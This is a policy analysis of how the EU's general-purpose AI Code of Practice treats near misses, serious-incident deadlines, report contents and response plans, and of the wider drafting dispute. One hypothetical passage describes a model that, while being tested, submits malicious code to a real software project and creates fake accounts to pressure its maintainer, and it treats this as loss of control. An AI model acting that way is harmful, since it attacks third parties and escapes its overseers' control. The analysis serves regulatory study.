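In July, Samwald and colleagues defined a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". This is broader than the wording in the second and third drafts, which required an incident to have been "close to occurring". Apart from the definition, the term appears in four measures:

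- Under Measure 2.1, a provider takes near misses into account when it lists the risks its model could pose.
- Under Measure 1.3, near misses are a reason to reassess the provider's Framework early, if they are likely to indicate that the risks from one of its models are unacceptable.
- Under Measure 7.6, they are an example of grounds for updating a Model Report.
- Under Measure 9.2, a report on a serious incident includes any connected patterns that the provider's monitoring has detected, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses".

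All but the last of these also cover near misses involving similar models, which can include a competitor's.

Measure 7.6 comes closest to a duty to report a near miss on its own. It requires a provider to update its Model Report only if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Read literally, the measure makes every near miss a reason to update, but one minor near miss will rarely undermine that case materially. When an update is required, the provider has to carry out a full risk assessment and give the AI Office the updated report, normally within five business days of approving it. The report must include a changelog explaining the reasons for the update, so the AI Office should learn about the near miss there.

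A near miss can now trigger an update by itself, which it could not do under the March draft. This is slower and less certain than an incident report, because the provider decides whether the near miss was important enough and the assessment has no fixed deadline.

Measure 9.2 also gives providers a practical reason to record near misses, since they can't describe a pattern after an incident without earlier records. Its weakness is that it covers only patterns the provider has detected, so a company with poor monitoring would have less to report.

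### The notice of substantial systemic risk

Sub-Measure 20.4 of the first draft called for notice from providers with "strong reason" to expect a substantial systemic risk, even if no event had occurred. Worrying test results could have been enough, even before the model's release.

The drafters were unsure what should count as a strong reason, and asked readers for their views. The question was hard because the Act treats every model in this class as posing systemic risk, so a provider needed some way to distinguish a risk that warranted a special notice from the risks it was already managing. The drafters didn't suggest a way to do this, and they set no deadline for the notice.

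In December, the drafters reduced the notice to a phrase in the opening paragraph of Commitment 19. The commitment's four measures covered notices about new models, Frameworks, assessments of those Frameworks and Model Reports, but not this one. In March, the drafters removed the phrase. In their note, they discussed when a provider must notify the AI Office of a new model, then reported "no major changes in the rest of the Commitment". This is defensible as a comparison with December, when no measure implemented the phrase. Compared with November, though, a whole duty had disappeared, and the drafters gave no reason in either set of notes.

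The March draft contained a partial substitute, through which the AI Office could have learned of a dangerous model before its launch. Under Measure II.9.2, a provider would send the AI Office an assessment of whether its Framework was adequate for a planned model, including any significant risks that could arise during development. If there were such risks and the situation changed materially, the provider would update the assessment at set milestones until release, but at most once every 12 weeks.

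The drafters said at the time that they expected to streamline this process further. In July they kept periodic assessments of the Framework but dropped the separate assessment for each planned model, along with the commitment to send assessments to the AI Office.

The final text still provides some early warning. A provider must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached, and the AI Office has access to the unredacted document. The Model Report must describe developments that materially change the risk landscape, such as a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. Measure 4.2 also requires a provider to act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. But the measure does not require the provider to tell the AI Office at that point, when a warning would be most useful.

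Employees could fill part of this gap by contacting the AI Office. Under the March draft, signatories would have committed not to retaliate against workers who gave the Office information about systemic risks. The final text lists non-retaliation only as one of seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture. The EU's whistleblower directive protects many of these workers regardless.

### The case for and against reporting near misses

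People can learn from near misses, as an example from aviation shows. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from a second airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. The second airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. Within two years of the crash, the United States set up a national system for reporting such incidents confidentially.

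AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. If five providers each see two similar near misses in a year, each may dismiss them as flukes. A regulator that received all ten reports would be more likely to notice a common cause. The final text requires providers to consider near misses involving similar models, but they will often not know about them because the Code does not require companies to share them with competitors.

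Early warning is already an accepted purpose of incident reporting in the EU. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, lists it first among the purposes of the reporting duty in Article 73. But that duty is triggered by harm, so the warning comes too late for the first people harmed.

The main legal objection to reporting near misses is that Article 55(1)(c) covers "serious incidents", and a near miss is by definition not one. Microsoft relied on this objection in its paper on the third draft, when it asked for all reporting beyond confirmed incidents to be voluntary. By then, the drafters had dropped separate near-miss reports, so the objection mainly affected near misses mentioned in a report on a real incident. The objection is weak in that case because the Act requires "relevant information about serious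 incidents", and earlier failures of the same kind are clearly relevant.

Microsoft's argument is much stronger for a near miss that leads to nothing. The drafters could have relied on Article 55(1)(b), on assessing and mitigating risks, which they had used in March as the basis for protecting workers from retaliation. That provision more naturally supports a duty to learn from near misses than a duty to report each one. This may be why the final text deals with near misses mostly under risk assessment, but the drafters did not say so.

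The number of reports is a more practical problem. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day, and its filters block one in a million because the user wants serious help with an attack. Each of those requests arguably "could have" led to a serious incident. That makes 1,000 near misses a day from one company. Even with the 100 safety staff that the chairs recommended, the AI Office would have to read ten reports per person every day of the year.

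The July definition makes this worse because it covers almost any blocked request. The earlier phrase "close to occurring" would exclude many of these requests, but providers could still disagree about how close an incident has to come. For example, they could disagree about whether a filter stopping a request for malware is a near miss or a safeguard working normally.

A reporting duty can also discourage providers from looking for near misses, because the provider with the best monitoring will find the most and may appear to have the most dangerous model. The American aviation system reduces this problem by keeping the identities of people who report confidential and giving them some protection from penalties. The Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing mentions only serious incidents, not near misses.

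These are good reasons not to require a separate report on every near miss, but they are less convincing as reasons to require no reporting at all. The Code could have required providers to send regular totals of blocked requests and to promptly report a few rare types of event, such as a model attacking a real target without being told to. The final text already accepts aggregate data on near misses, but only after a serious incident has happened.

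### A test that reaches a real software project

Suppose an event of roughly this rare type happens while a government institute tests a provider's model with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submits malicious code to a real software project and creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejects the code, and no harm results.

Suppose also that the model attacks just as often when the institute replays the scenario and tells it that its target is a real, unrelated person.

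If the Code covers the model, the event is probably not a serious incident under any of the four texts. Nobody has died or suffered serious harm, and no critical infrastructure has failed. The closest category is serious cybersecurity breaches. The glossary of the March draft defined a cyberattack as an action that compromises a computer system's contents, which excludes an attempt that compromises nothing. The final text has no such definition, so someone could argue that the attempt itself counts, but "serious cybersecurity breach" suggests an actual breach.

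It is a near miss in the ordinary sense, because malicious code in a real project can spread to everyone who uses the software. Under the first draft, the provider would have had to report it. Even the narrow condition that the incident "originate" from the model would have been easy to meet, since the model had submitted the code. The replays might also have given the provider "strong reason" to send a notice of substantial systemic risk, because loss of control was on the draft's list of risks. The second draft would only have encouraged the provider to report the near miss. Under the third, the AI Office would have received an incident report mentioning it only if a similar attack had later caused serious harm.

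Under the final text, the question is whether the event materially undermines the provider's case for accepting the model's risks. The provider could argue that its case depends on safeguards that were off during the test. This argument is reasonable for the risk of criminals using the model for cyberattacks, if the safeguards reliably stop them. It is less persuasive for loss of control, where the concern is how the model behaves without being told to attack anyone. The provider could not dismiss the tested version as a different model, because the final text's definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.

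If the provider decided that its case still held, it would not have to update its Model Report immediately. The test results should still appear in the next six-monthly update, provided the model is among the provider's most capable and no exception applies. Other companies with similar models would also have to take the event into account, but they could only if the institute or the provider told them about it or published the findings.

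## Deadlines, report contents and response plans

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code's drafters gradually turned this requirement into a timetable and a list of report contents. Planning for incidents, however, takes up less of the final text than it did of the first draft.

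### From "undue delay" to a number of days

Measure 18 of the European Commission's first draft repeated the phrase "without undue delay" without explaining it. The second draft named three factors that determine how much delay is too much: how serious the incident is, to what extent it is ongoing, and whether the AI Office or anyone else outside the company can respond to it. Signatories would take particular care to avoid delay while an incident continued.

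These factors are sensible, since a warning about malware that is still spreading is far more useful today than in three weeks. But each provider would have weighed them for itself, with no upper limit on the delay, and could have sincerely concluded that three weeks was reasonable.

Specific deadlines first appeared in March 2025, in the European Commission's third draft of the Code. The drafters wrote that they had adapted Article 73 of the AI Act, on high-risk AI systems, because stakeholders wanted clearer timelines and thought a tiered system might be appropriate. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the limits under that article as 15 days in general, 10 days if the incident may have caused a death and two days for widespread infringements. The Act also applies the two-day limit to critical infrastructure. The Code's limits of two, 10 and 15 days therefore come from the Act, but the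 drafters added the five-day limit for cybersecurity incidents, a category that Article 73 does not have.

| Step | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No number | No number | 2 days | 2 days |
| First report: serious cybersecurity incident or breach, including stolen weights | No number | No number | 5 days | 5 days |
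| First report: death (in the third draft, grave physical harm) | No number | No number | 10 days | 10 days |
| First report: other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights | No number | No number | 15 days | 15 days |
| Interim reports | None | Updates "where appropriate" | At least every 4 weeks until resolved | At least every 4 weeks until resolved |
| Closing report | None | None | Within 60 days of resolution | Within 60 days of resolution |
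| Minimum period for keeping records | None | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |

The drafters said in the European Commission's opening document that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments. That description is more accurate for the incident commitment than for monitoring, because the incident commitment had no KPIs to remove in March.

In July, Samwald and colleagues kept every deadline but changed some of the wording around them. The March draft required a first report "immediately, and not later than" the limit. The final text omits "immediately", but the number of days is still better understood as an upper limit, because companies promise in Commitment 9 to report without undue delay. It would be hard for a company to argue that the omission entitles it to use the whole period.

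In the March draft, the five-day period ran from the day the provider learned of a cybersecurity incident. In the July text, it ran from the day the provider learned that its model was involved. The change matters when criminals use the model against another organisation, because the provider may read about the attack weeks before it discovers the connection. It makes no difference when someone steals the model.

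The drafters also narrowed the option to combine reports. The March draft let a provider report several similar events together or separately. The final text lets it add later incidents to the first incident's reports only if they occur "within the reporting timelines". That phrase could refer to the few days before the first report or the months before the last one. On the second reading, a provider that had already reported one death could wait until its next four-weekly update to report a similar one, instead of reporting it within 10 days.

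Neither text limits how long an incident can stay open. Under the final text, an incident is resolved once the provider has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The provider therefore has considerable control over when the 60 days begin. It has some incentive to resolve the incident, because it must keep sending updates while the incident is open.

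### Are fixed periods a good idea?

The AI Office can easily check whether a provider met a fixed deadline. Under the December wording, it would have had to argue about each delay on its facts, mostly using information held by the provider. An engineer who wants to report an incident can also point to the deadline when colleagues would rather wait for more legal advice. And if two providers have similar incidents in the same week, a fixed deadline gives the Office a better chance of noticing the connection while it can still act.

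Reporting in stages answers much of the objection that a company working quickly will make mistakes and that writing reports takes time from the people dealing with the incident. The provider can send what it knows, record what is missing and correct mistakes later. The second draft already treated reports as unfinished documents to which signatories would keep adding evidence, but it did not specify how often.

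A more serious problem is that the kind of harm is a poor guide to urgency. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a common medicine to someone who then dies, the provider has 10 days to report the death, even if the chatbot is still giving other users the same answer. If a model contributes to permanent damage at a power station that has already shut down, the provider has two days, although the first case may be far more urgent. The three factors from December would have handled such cases better.

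The drafters could have kept both a maximum reporting time for every incident and an instruction to report ongoing incidents sooner. A provider can still read that instruction into "without undue delay", but the final text no longer explains the phrase.

Deadlines also depend on when a company accepts that its model was involved. A short deadline may encourage a nervous company to investigate slowly, especially as the Code does not clearly require it to follow up weak suspicions. A better duty to investigate would address this, whereas a longer deadline would leave the same incentive in place.

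Both the March and July texts allow exceptions in "exceptional circumstances", which they do not define. A provider whose own systems are down after an attack would have a good case for an exception. A complicated investigation would be a weaker reason, because the first report can be incomplete.

### One attack, four months of reports

Suppose the malware attack on a hospital's patient records, discussed earlier, lasts for weeks, and the provider learns on Monday 1 June 2026 that criminals used its model to write the malware. The five-day limit applies, so its first report is due by Saturday 6 June. Weekends presumably count, because the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere, as in the deadline for sending an updated Model Report.

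If the provider files on 6 June and the incident remains unresolved, it must send updates by 4 July and 1 August. The hospital has recovered its records by 10 August, when the provider finishes repairing the safeguard that the criminals got past. The closing report is due by 9 October, and the provider must keep it until at least October 2031.

The Code does not explain how the deadlines apply if a patient dies on 20 June because doctors cannot see the records. The provider has already reported the attack, and its next update is not due until 4 July. If it learns of the death and the connection on the same day, the 10-day limit for deaths expires on 30 June. The safest course is to report the death by then, either separately or in an early update.

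Under the second draft, the provider would have had to report without delay while the attack continued, and then update its report where appropriate. Depending on how conscientious it was, it might have told the AI Office before 6 June or sent a single report in the autumn.

### What a report must contain

Under Measure 9.2 of the final text by Samwald and colleagues, a complete report covers:

1. when the incident began and ended, or the best estimates;
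2. the harm, and the person or group who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available on the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis;
9. any related patterns that the provider's monitoring has detected.

The first draft had no such list. The second had eight elements, which correspond to the first eight here, but it did not specifically mention the victims. In March the drafters added the victims and a ninth element, known near misses. In July they broadened the ninth element to patterns found through monitoring.

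The more important change in March was to divide the list between reports. The provider must include the first seven elements in its initial report but can leave the root cause analysis and the ninth element until later. Nobody could do a serious root cause analysis in two days, so without this division companies would probably have filled that section with guesses.

The analysis has to describe the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. In the hospital case, the provider might find the criminals' requests, the code they received and the filter that should have blocked it, though an open-weight provider may not even have the requests. It would be much harder to explain why the model complied with one version of a request after refusing ten others. Developers cannot yet fully explain such differences, so "root cause" will often mean the last safeguard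 that failed.

The seventh element is unusual because it has the company advise its regulator. This makes sense when outsiders can limit the damage, which was one of the December factors. For example, the provider in the hospital case could recommend warning other hospitals that use the same software.

Between March and July, the drafters removed "as far as it is reconstructable" from the requirement to describe the chain of events, and "as far as possible" from the requirement to describe the model's outputs. This has little practical effect, because providers still only have to give each item on the list to the best of their knowledge. They must record any gaps, and the level of detail depends on how severe the incident was. The final text also allows redactions, but only where another EU law makes them necessary.

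The December draft committed signatories to following any guidance and templates from the AI Office, and its list of eight elements applied only if there were none. From March the list was a minimum even where official guidance or templates existed, so signatories would still have to cover every element if an official form was shorter.

### Keeping the records

The second draft required providers to keep for at least 12 months the documentation they produced when identifying, reporting and responding to serious incidents. In March the drafters increased this to 36 months. They cited multiple requests from stakeholders who found 12 months too short, but did not give the stakeholders' reasons.

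A longer retention period could help people harmed by a model, who may take years to bring a case. By then, the provider may have deleted the only evidence of what the model wrote. A longer period could also help reveal slow patterns. If a model contributes to one unusual accident a year, a company that deletes its files after 12 months may never have records of two accidents to compare.

Samwald and colleagues raised the minimum again, to five years, without explaining why. They also lengthened the period for the Code's general documentation. In March it was 12 months after a model's retirement, and in July it became 10 years after the model's release. The five-year rule may be part of that broader change.

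Since March, the period has run from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. It remains subject to EU law, including data protection law, which matters because these files may contain a victim's private conversations. The rule covers only information the provider gathers while carrying out the incident commitment, and logging remains optional.

### Legal risk and reports under other laws

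In the second draft, the incident commitment included an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In March the drafters marked the assurance as material for a future recital, and it is in recital (j) of the final text.

The move probably makes little difference, because the assurance only records how signatories understand their own reports and cannot bind a court. It also does not promise immunity, so if a report describes a safeguard that the company knew was broken, the AI Office can investigate that fact whether or not the report counts as an admission.

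act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a law firm, compares this with notices of personal data breaches, which do not automatically lead to penalties under EU data protection law. The firm adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. Much will depend on how the AI Office treats the first companies that report. If it penalises them mainly for what they disclosed, others will read "reasonable likelihood" as narrowly as they can.

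The second draft allowed signatories to send the AI Office a report they had already made under another law, such as the cybersecurity directive NIS2. The March and July versions of the incident commitment omit this option, and the drafters did not explain why.

One possible reason, though this is only an inference, is that the reports serve different purposes. A NIS2 report concerns an attack on an organisation's networks and services, and may not cover what a model wrote or which of its safeguards failed. Once the drafters had set minimum contents for every report, they would probably have found it hard to justify accepting a substitute that omitted half of them.

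The reporting burden falls on companies while they are handling an emergency. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. A provider subject to both regimes would also have to send the AI Office a separate report within five days, then updates every four weeks. It could copy text from one report to another, but it would have to track two sets of deadlines.

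The rules for high-risk systems are more lenient on this point. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission has proposed that in sectors with equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure under NIS2, providers should use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. The Code takes its deadlines from Article 73 but has no similar exemption. As a compromise, it could have accepted the NIS2 report as the first report and required the missing elements later.

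### Response plans

The European Commission's first draft required signatories to plan for serious incidents as well as report them. Under Sub-Measure 18.2, they would set up response processes, decide beforehand which corrective measures they might take, and explain when they would take them. A plan might include suspending accounts, disconnecting the model from a tool, reverting to an earlier version or withdrawing the model.

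The drafters asked readers what corrective measures were possible and whether the Code should specify when to use them. They also asked what response processes would suit open-weight and open-source providers.

In December the drafters moved the sub-measure to Measure 4.5, in the commitment on the Safety and Security Framework. They explained that some respondents thought it would fit better in other parts of the Code. The move would have let the AI Office read a company's plan before anything went wrong, because the Office would have access to the unredacted Framework.

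The response plan is hard to find in the final text. Measure 1.1, which lists what a Framework must contain, does not mention one. The nearest item is a high-level description of the safeguards a provider would need once a model reaches each risk tier. Those safeguards depend on how dangerous the model is, and the description need not cover what staff would do after an attack. Commitment 9 requires processes for tracking, documenting and reporting information about incidents and possible corrective measures, which is also different from deciding in advance how to respond.

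Providers must still respond to serious incidents. Measure 1.2 requires them to mitigate systemic risks continuously, "including addressing serious incidents as appropriate", and Measure 4.2 applies if a risk has become unacceptable. They must also describe their response in the incident report. The second draft required both this description and a response plan made in advance, but the final text dropped the plan.

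The reason the drafters gave in December for moving the plan to the Framework does not explain why the final list of the Framework's contents leaves the plan out. They may have thought that a general duty to address incidents was enough, or they may have accidentally dropped the plan while shortening the text.

A response plan made before an incident is valuable because withdrawing a model is expensive. Thousands of businesses may depend on the model, and the executives who decide will be under pressure to wait for more evidence. They will find it harder to justify delay if the company has already settled what evidence would warrant a withdrawal and who can order one at the weekend. The two-day deadline is another reason to plan ahead, since the first report must describe the provider's intended response.

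Response plans can become paperwork that nobody reads, and because incidents vary a great deal, a company that follows a rigid plan may do the wrong thing quickly. The November wording would have reduced the risk of rigidity by leaving a provider plenty of room for judgement. It only required the provider to name the measures it might take and when.

The final text does not directly answer the question about open-weight models. A provider can't recall downloaded copies, but it can publish a warning, release a safer version, ask hosting sites to remove the old one and tell developers which safeguards to add. The definition of a resolved incident seems to allow for this, because it requires the provider to repair the harm only "if possible". An open-weight provider could therefore close an incident while the dangerous version was still in circulation, as long as it had also taken measures to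 mitigate the continuing risk. Without that flexibility, it might have to send updates every four weeks indefinitely. But the AI Office would need to check carefully whether the measures had had any effect.

### The Commission's template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, four months after the final text. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c) and says its fields follow the Code. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting.

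A common form makes reports easier to compare and partly provides the streamlined reporting that the drafters had asked about in November 2024. It does not appear to settle what counts as a reasonable likelihood or exceptional circumstances, or when a provider becomes "aware" of its model's involvement. The summary by act legal repeats the Code's nine elements and its deadlines but does not answer these questions.

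The firm also said one would expect the template to have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that it lacks one. This is a small omission, but the AI Office needs that information to know which deadline comes next.

The European Commission states in its September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk systems that the guidance does not cover the separate duty in Article 55(1)(c). A model provider can borrow its reasoning, for example on indirect causes, but cannot be sure that the AI Office will apply it to models.

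The uncertainty had practical consequences in a case from September 2026. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported a Commission spokesperson's confirmation that OpenAI had not submitted a formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented the lack of a report as a failure to follow EU rules, but also wrote that the law was not entirely clear about how serious an incident had to be before a company must report it. If so, the missing report does not by itself prove a breach. Where a report is due, however, informal contact cannot replace it, because such contact starts no timetable and need not cover the nine elements.

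### A report from OpenAI

The deadlines had been in the Code for a year before the AI Office could enforce the underlying duty. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described incidents at AI companies as the rules' first test.

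OpenAI, which has signed the Code, had filed at least one serious incident report by 8 September 2026. On that date, Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required the report. On 19 October, Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable, but that future incidents might not be. If both are writing about the same incident, they disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it.

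A company that is unsure still has some reason to file. The report is not an admission, and an unnecessary report does the company less harm than a missed deadline. The AI Office also gets information it might otherwise have had to request.

Filing the first report commits a signatory to the rest of the timetable. OpenAI's next update was due by 6 October if the incident was still unresolved, and its closing report was due by 7 November if it had resolved the incident by 8 September. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI met these dates, because Commitment 9 does not require signatories to publish incident reports.

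## The wider dispute over how demanding the Code should be

Many objections to the monitoring and incident measures were specific versions of two complaints about the whole Code. Companies and trade associations said the drafters were adding duties beyond those in the AI Act, while rights groups and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) said the drafters were dropping duties the Act imposed. Both sides relied on the principle that a code of practice can explain the law but cannot rewrite it.

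### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

Industry argued that the Code exists to help providers comply with Articles 53 and 55, and that only the EU's legislators can create new duties. It said the drafts contained duties the legislators had not created, including some they had considered and rejected, and that the drafters should therefore delete those duties or make them voluntary.

In its paper on the second draft, Google complained of "scope creep" and of ideas that legislators had already "debated and rejected". Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, cited mandatory external assessment as an example of a rejected idea that had come back.

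The legal scholar Martin Ebers made the argument on constitutional grounds in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). He wrote that the Commission would have to approve the Code through an implementing act for it to take effect, and the European Court of Justice has repeatedly held that such acts may not amend or supplement a law. He also objected that the drafting had no procedural rules, no input from the European Parliament and no oversight by member states. The last two objections are overstated, since the chairs presented their work to MEPs and national experts, though neither group had a vote on the text.

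The usual reply is that the Code is voluntary. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, stressed that the binding rules are in the Act and that a provider can comply with them in other ways. Ebers had anticipated this reply and expected the Code to shape how the Commission interprets the law, even for companies that choose another route.

A better reply to the charge of overreach is that Article 56 calls for detail, and any detail looks like an addition to a text as short as Article 55. For example, "without undue delay" has to mean some number of days, and a provider cannot assess the risks from a model's use, as Article 55(1)(b) requires, without some evidence of how people use it. The charge is therefore weaker against incident deadlines and monitoring in general than against mandatory external assessment. It is stronger against particular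 additions, such as the duty to report stolen weights even if they have not yet harmed anyone.

Ebers took his own examples from external evaluation and copyright. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, written by a group of companies, did raise concerns about the incident commitment, because it would have bound signatories to follow guidance and templates that the AI Office had not yet written. The paper asked that signatories commit only to "considering" them. The concern was reasonable, but the Commission's eventual template followed the Code's own list of report contents.

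### Was it too prescriptive?

Companies argued that the Code should set outcomes and let providers decide how to reach them, even where the Act's scope allowed more detailed rules. They said that safety methods change quickly, so a detailed rule may still require a method after better ones exist. They added that the people who do the safety work would often have to write the required reports.

Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* gave the example of expecting providers to commit a set percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment. A company that automated half of its testing could then look less careful than one that did all of its testing by hand. Google similarly warned that the key performance indicators (KPIs) would create perverse incentives. The drafters came to partly agree, and dropped the KPIs in March.

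Twelve digital industry associations wrote that the third draft was an encouraging but insufficient step and still required too much reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

In reply to objections about cost, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the rules on systemic risk would then cover only about 25 models, and the drafters' expectation that they would apply to between five and 15 companies at any given point. It added that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost a small fraction of what a company spends on the computing power to train such a model. That comparison is fair on financial cost, but it doesn't fully answer the companies' objection, because experienced safety staff are harder to obtain than chips.

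A second reply is that outcomes are hard to enforce when nobody can measure them. If the Code requires only "appropriate" monitoring, a conscientious company may do more than it needs to, while a careless one does very little and waits for the AI Office to object. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from the think tank interface, describes a choice between specific rules that become obsolete and vague rules that leave companies uncertain. Companies asked for both flexibility and legal certainty, often in the same paper, but to some extent they had to choose between them.

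By July 2025 the industry no longer agreed about the Code. Bitkom (2025), the German digital association, found the final text simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts, but still criticised vague testing duties and bureaucracy. BSA (2025), which represents software companies including Microsoft, found it more flexible and better aligned with the Act. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) was much harsher, calling the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" even after the drafters had streamlined them.

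CCIA Europe also said that signatories would be at a disadvantage compared with companies that did not sign. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's promise of less paperwork and more legal certainty for signatories. CCIA Europe would be right only if the AI Office accepted less from non-signatories than the Code requires of signatories.

### Was it being weakened?

The opposing side also based its argument on the Act, saying that drafters could not remove duties any more than they could add them. The Act requires providers to address risks to rights and democracy, but the third draft made addressing most of them optional, so in this side's view the Commission should have refused to approve it.

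The Act's negotiators made this case in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*. Their footnotes cite Court of Justice rulings that only the legislature can adopt the essential rules on a subject. Two weeks later, Ebers used a similar principle to argue that the same draft demanded too much. Both arguments could be right, because they concern different provisions.

CDT, the digital rights group, also argued that the inclusion of rights breaches among the serious incidents that must be reported was a sign that legislators wanted the Code to cover risks to fundamental rights thoroughly. The inclusion shows that legislators expected general-purpose models to be involved in such breaches, but not that every risk of a breach is systemic, because one unlawful decision about one person can be a serious incident.

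*Civil society's urgent warning* responded to arguments for the March text, including that it built on safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories said that all but one of the frameworks cited in the drafters' explainer made no serious attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material. If so, relying on existing frameworks would have carried their omissions into the Code. The signatories also feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

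One complaint from Parliament concerned the definition of serious incidents. On 17 February 2025, Brando Benifei, the Italian MEP who had co-led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told its internal market committee that the second draft's definition did not fully match the Act, according to Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025). The newsletter does not explain the mismatch, but he probably meant the draft's suggested focus, which left out rights breaches. The drafters dropped that focus three weeks later without naming Benifei, so his influence is only an inference.

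The best reply to the charge of weakening is that a Code weaker than its first draft could still have met the Act's standard. Critics who compared later drafts with the first showed that many provisions had come to demand less, including those on near misses and the licence terms for monitoring. This did not show that the Code demanded less than the Act, because the November draft could have asked for more than the law required, as companies believed it did.

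A cross-party group of MEPs repeated the charge in July, in written questions to the Commission about "last-minute removal of key areas". Bertuzzi (2025) reported the questions in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* the day before the Code's publication. The MEPs named public transparency among these areas and also objected to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. Monitoring is part of risk assessment in the final text, so the second objection may have included it, but the published extracts of the questions mention neither monitoring nor incidents.

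Benifei and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara were both in that group, but they welcomed the finished Code as a balance between industry's concerns and civil society's demands, including on risk monitoring, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. The two positions are compatible, since a politician who has lost an argument over the text may still want companies to sign the final version.

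### The drafters' own view

The drafters took a middle position. They believed the science of AI safety was too immature for them to responsibly fix every method in advance, but that a code with no definite commitments would be useless to providers and regulators. The European Commission reported in March that the chairs had stressed the need to balance clear commitments against other considerations, given how quickly the state of the art was changing. Judging by their notes on monitoring, the main one was flexibility.

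The drafters had also wanted the burden on providers to depend on the risk. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an American think tank's analysis of the first draft, quotes their view that a model needs fewer measures if it is no more capable than models already used safely. The final text's exemptions for "similarly safe" models apply much the same idea. CSIS also quotes the drafters' warning that they had assumed only a small number of models and providers would be involved, and might have to change the Code significantly if this proved wrong.

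Companies said the balance still favoured detail. Küsters had the opposite worry, that the Code would merely approve what companies already did. Caroli and Uuk provide some evidence for both him and the drafters, reporting that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry best practice. If so, the companies' warnings about unworkable burdens seem exaggerated, but the Code also seems unlikely to make the best companies much safer.

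Writing down existing practice still has some value. A company can abandon a voluntary policy when a competitor gets ahead, but a signatory that stops reporting incidents has to explain itself to a regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute took roughly this view in March, when it saw "considerable value" in a shared standard but thought the Code would work for now as a compliance tool rather than a way of raising standards.

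In *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025), Marietje Schaake, who chaired the drafters' group on governance, responded to the critical letter from Parliament's negotiators. She noted its strong wording on the law's scope and its suggestions for improving the Code's language. After the Code was published, Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) defended it, arguing that it could help shape AI governance worldwide despite the drama of its drafting.

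### Who had access to the drafters

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by headcount. According to CSIS, the first plenary was 4 per cent model providers, 21 per cent other industry and more than two-thirds academics and individual experts.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, however, argued in their investigation *Coded for Privileged Access* that headcount is a poor measure of influence. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees to the provider workshops. Everyone else attended large online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. At the one workshop dedicated to civil society, held after the third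 draft, the organisers reportedly said that only minor changes were still possible.

According to the investigators' sources, participants also never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Those minutes would be the most direct evidence of what companies asked for and how the chairs answered.

Drafters had reason to give providers special access, because finding out whether a company can finish a root cause analysis in ten days requires asking people who do such analyses. Caroli and Uuk called the workshops "understandable" for this reason, but noted that civil society had no equivalent. Caroli had predicted in the CSIS analysis that the most important discussions would probably take place in the workshops. The arrangement was unfair mainly because it was secret and one-sided, since rights groups could not correct a company's claim about what was feasible if they never heard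 it.

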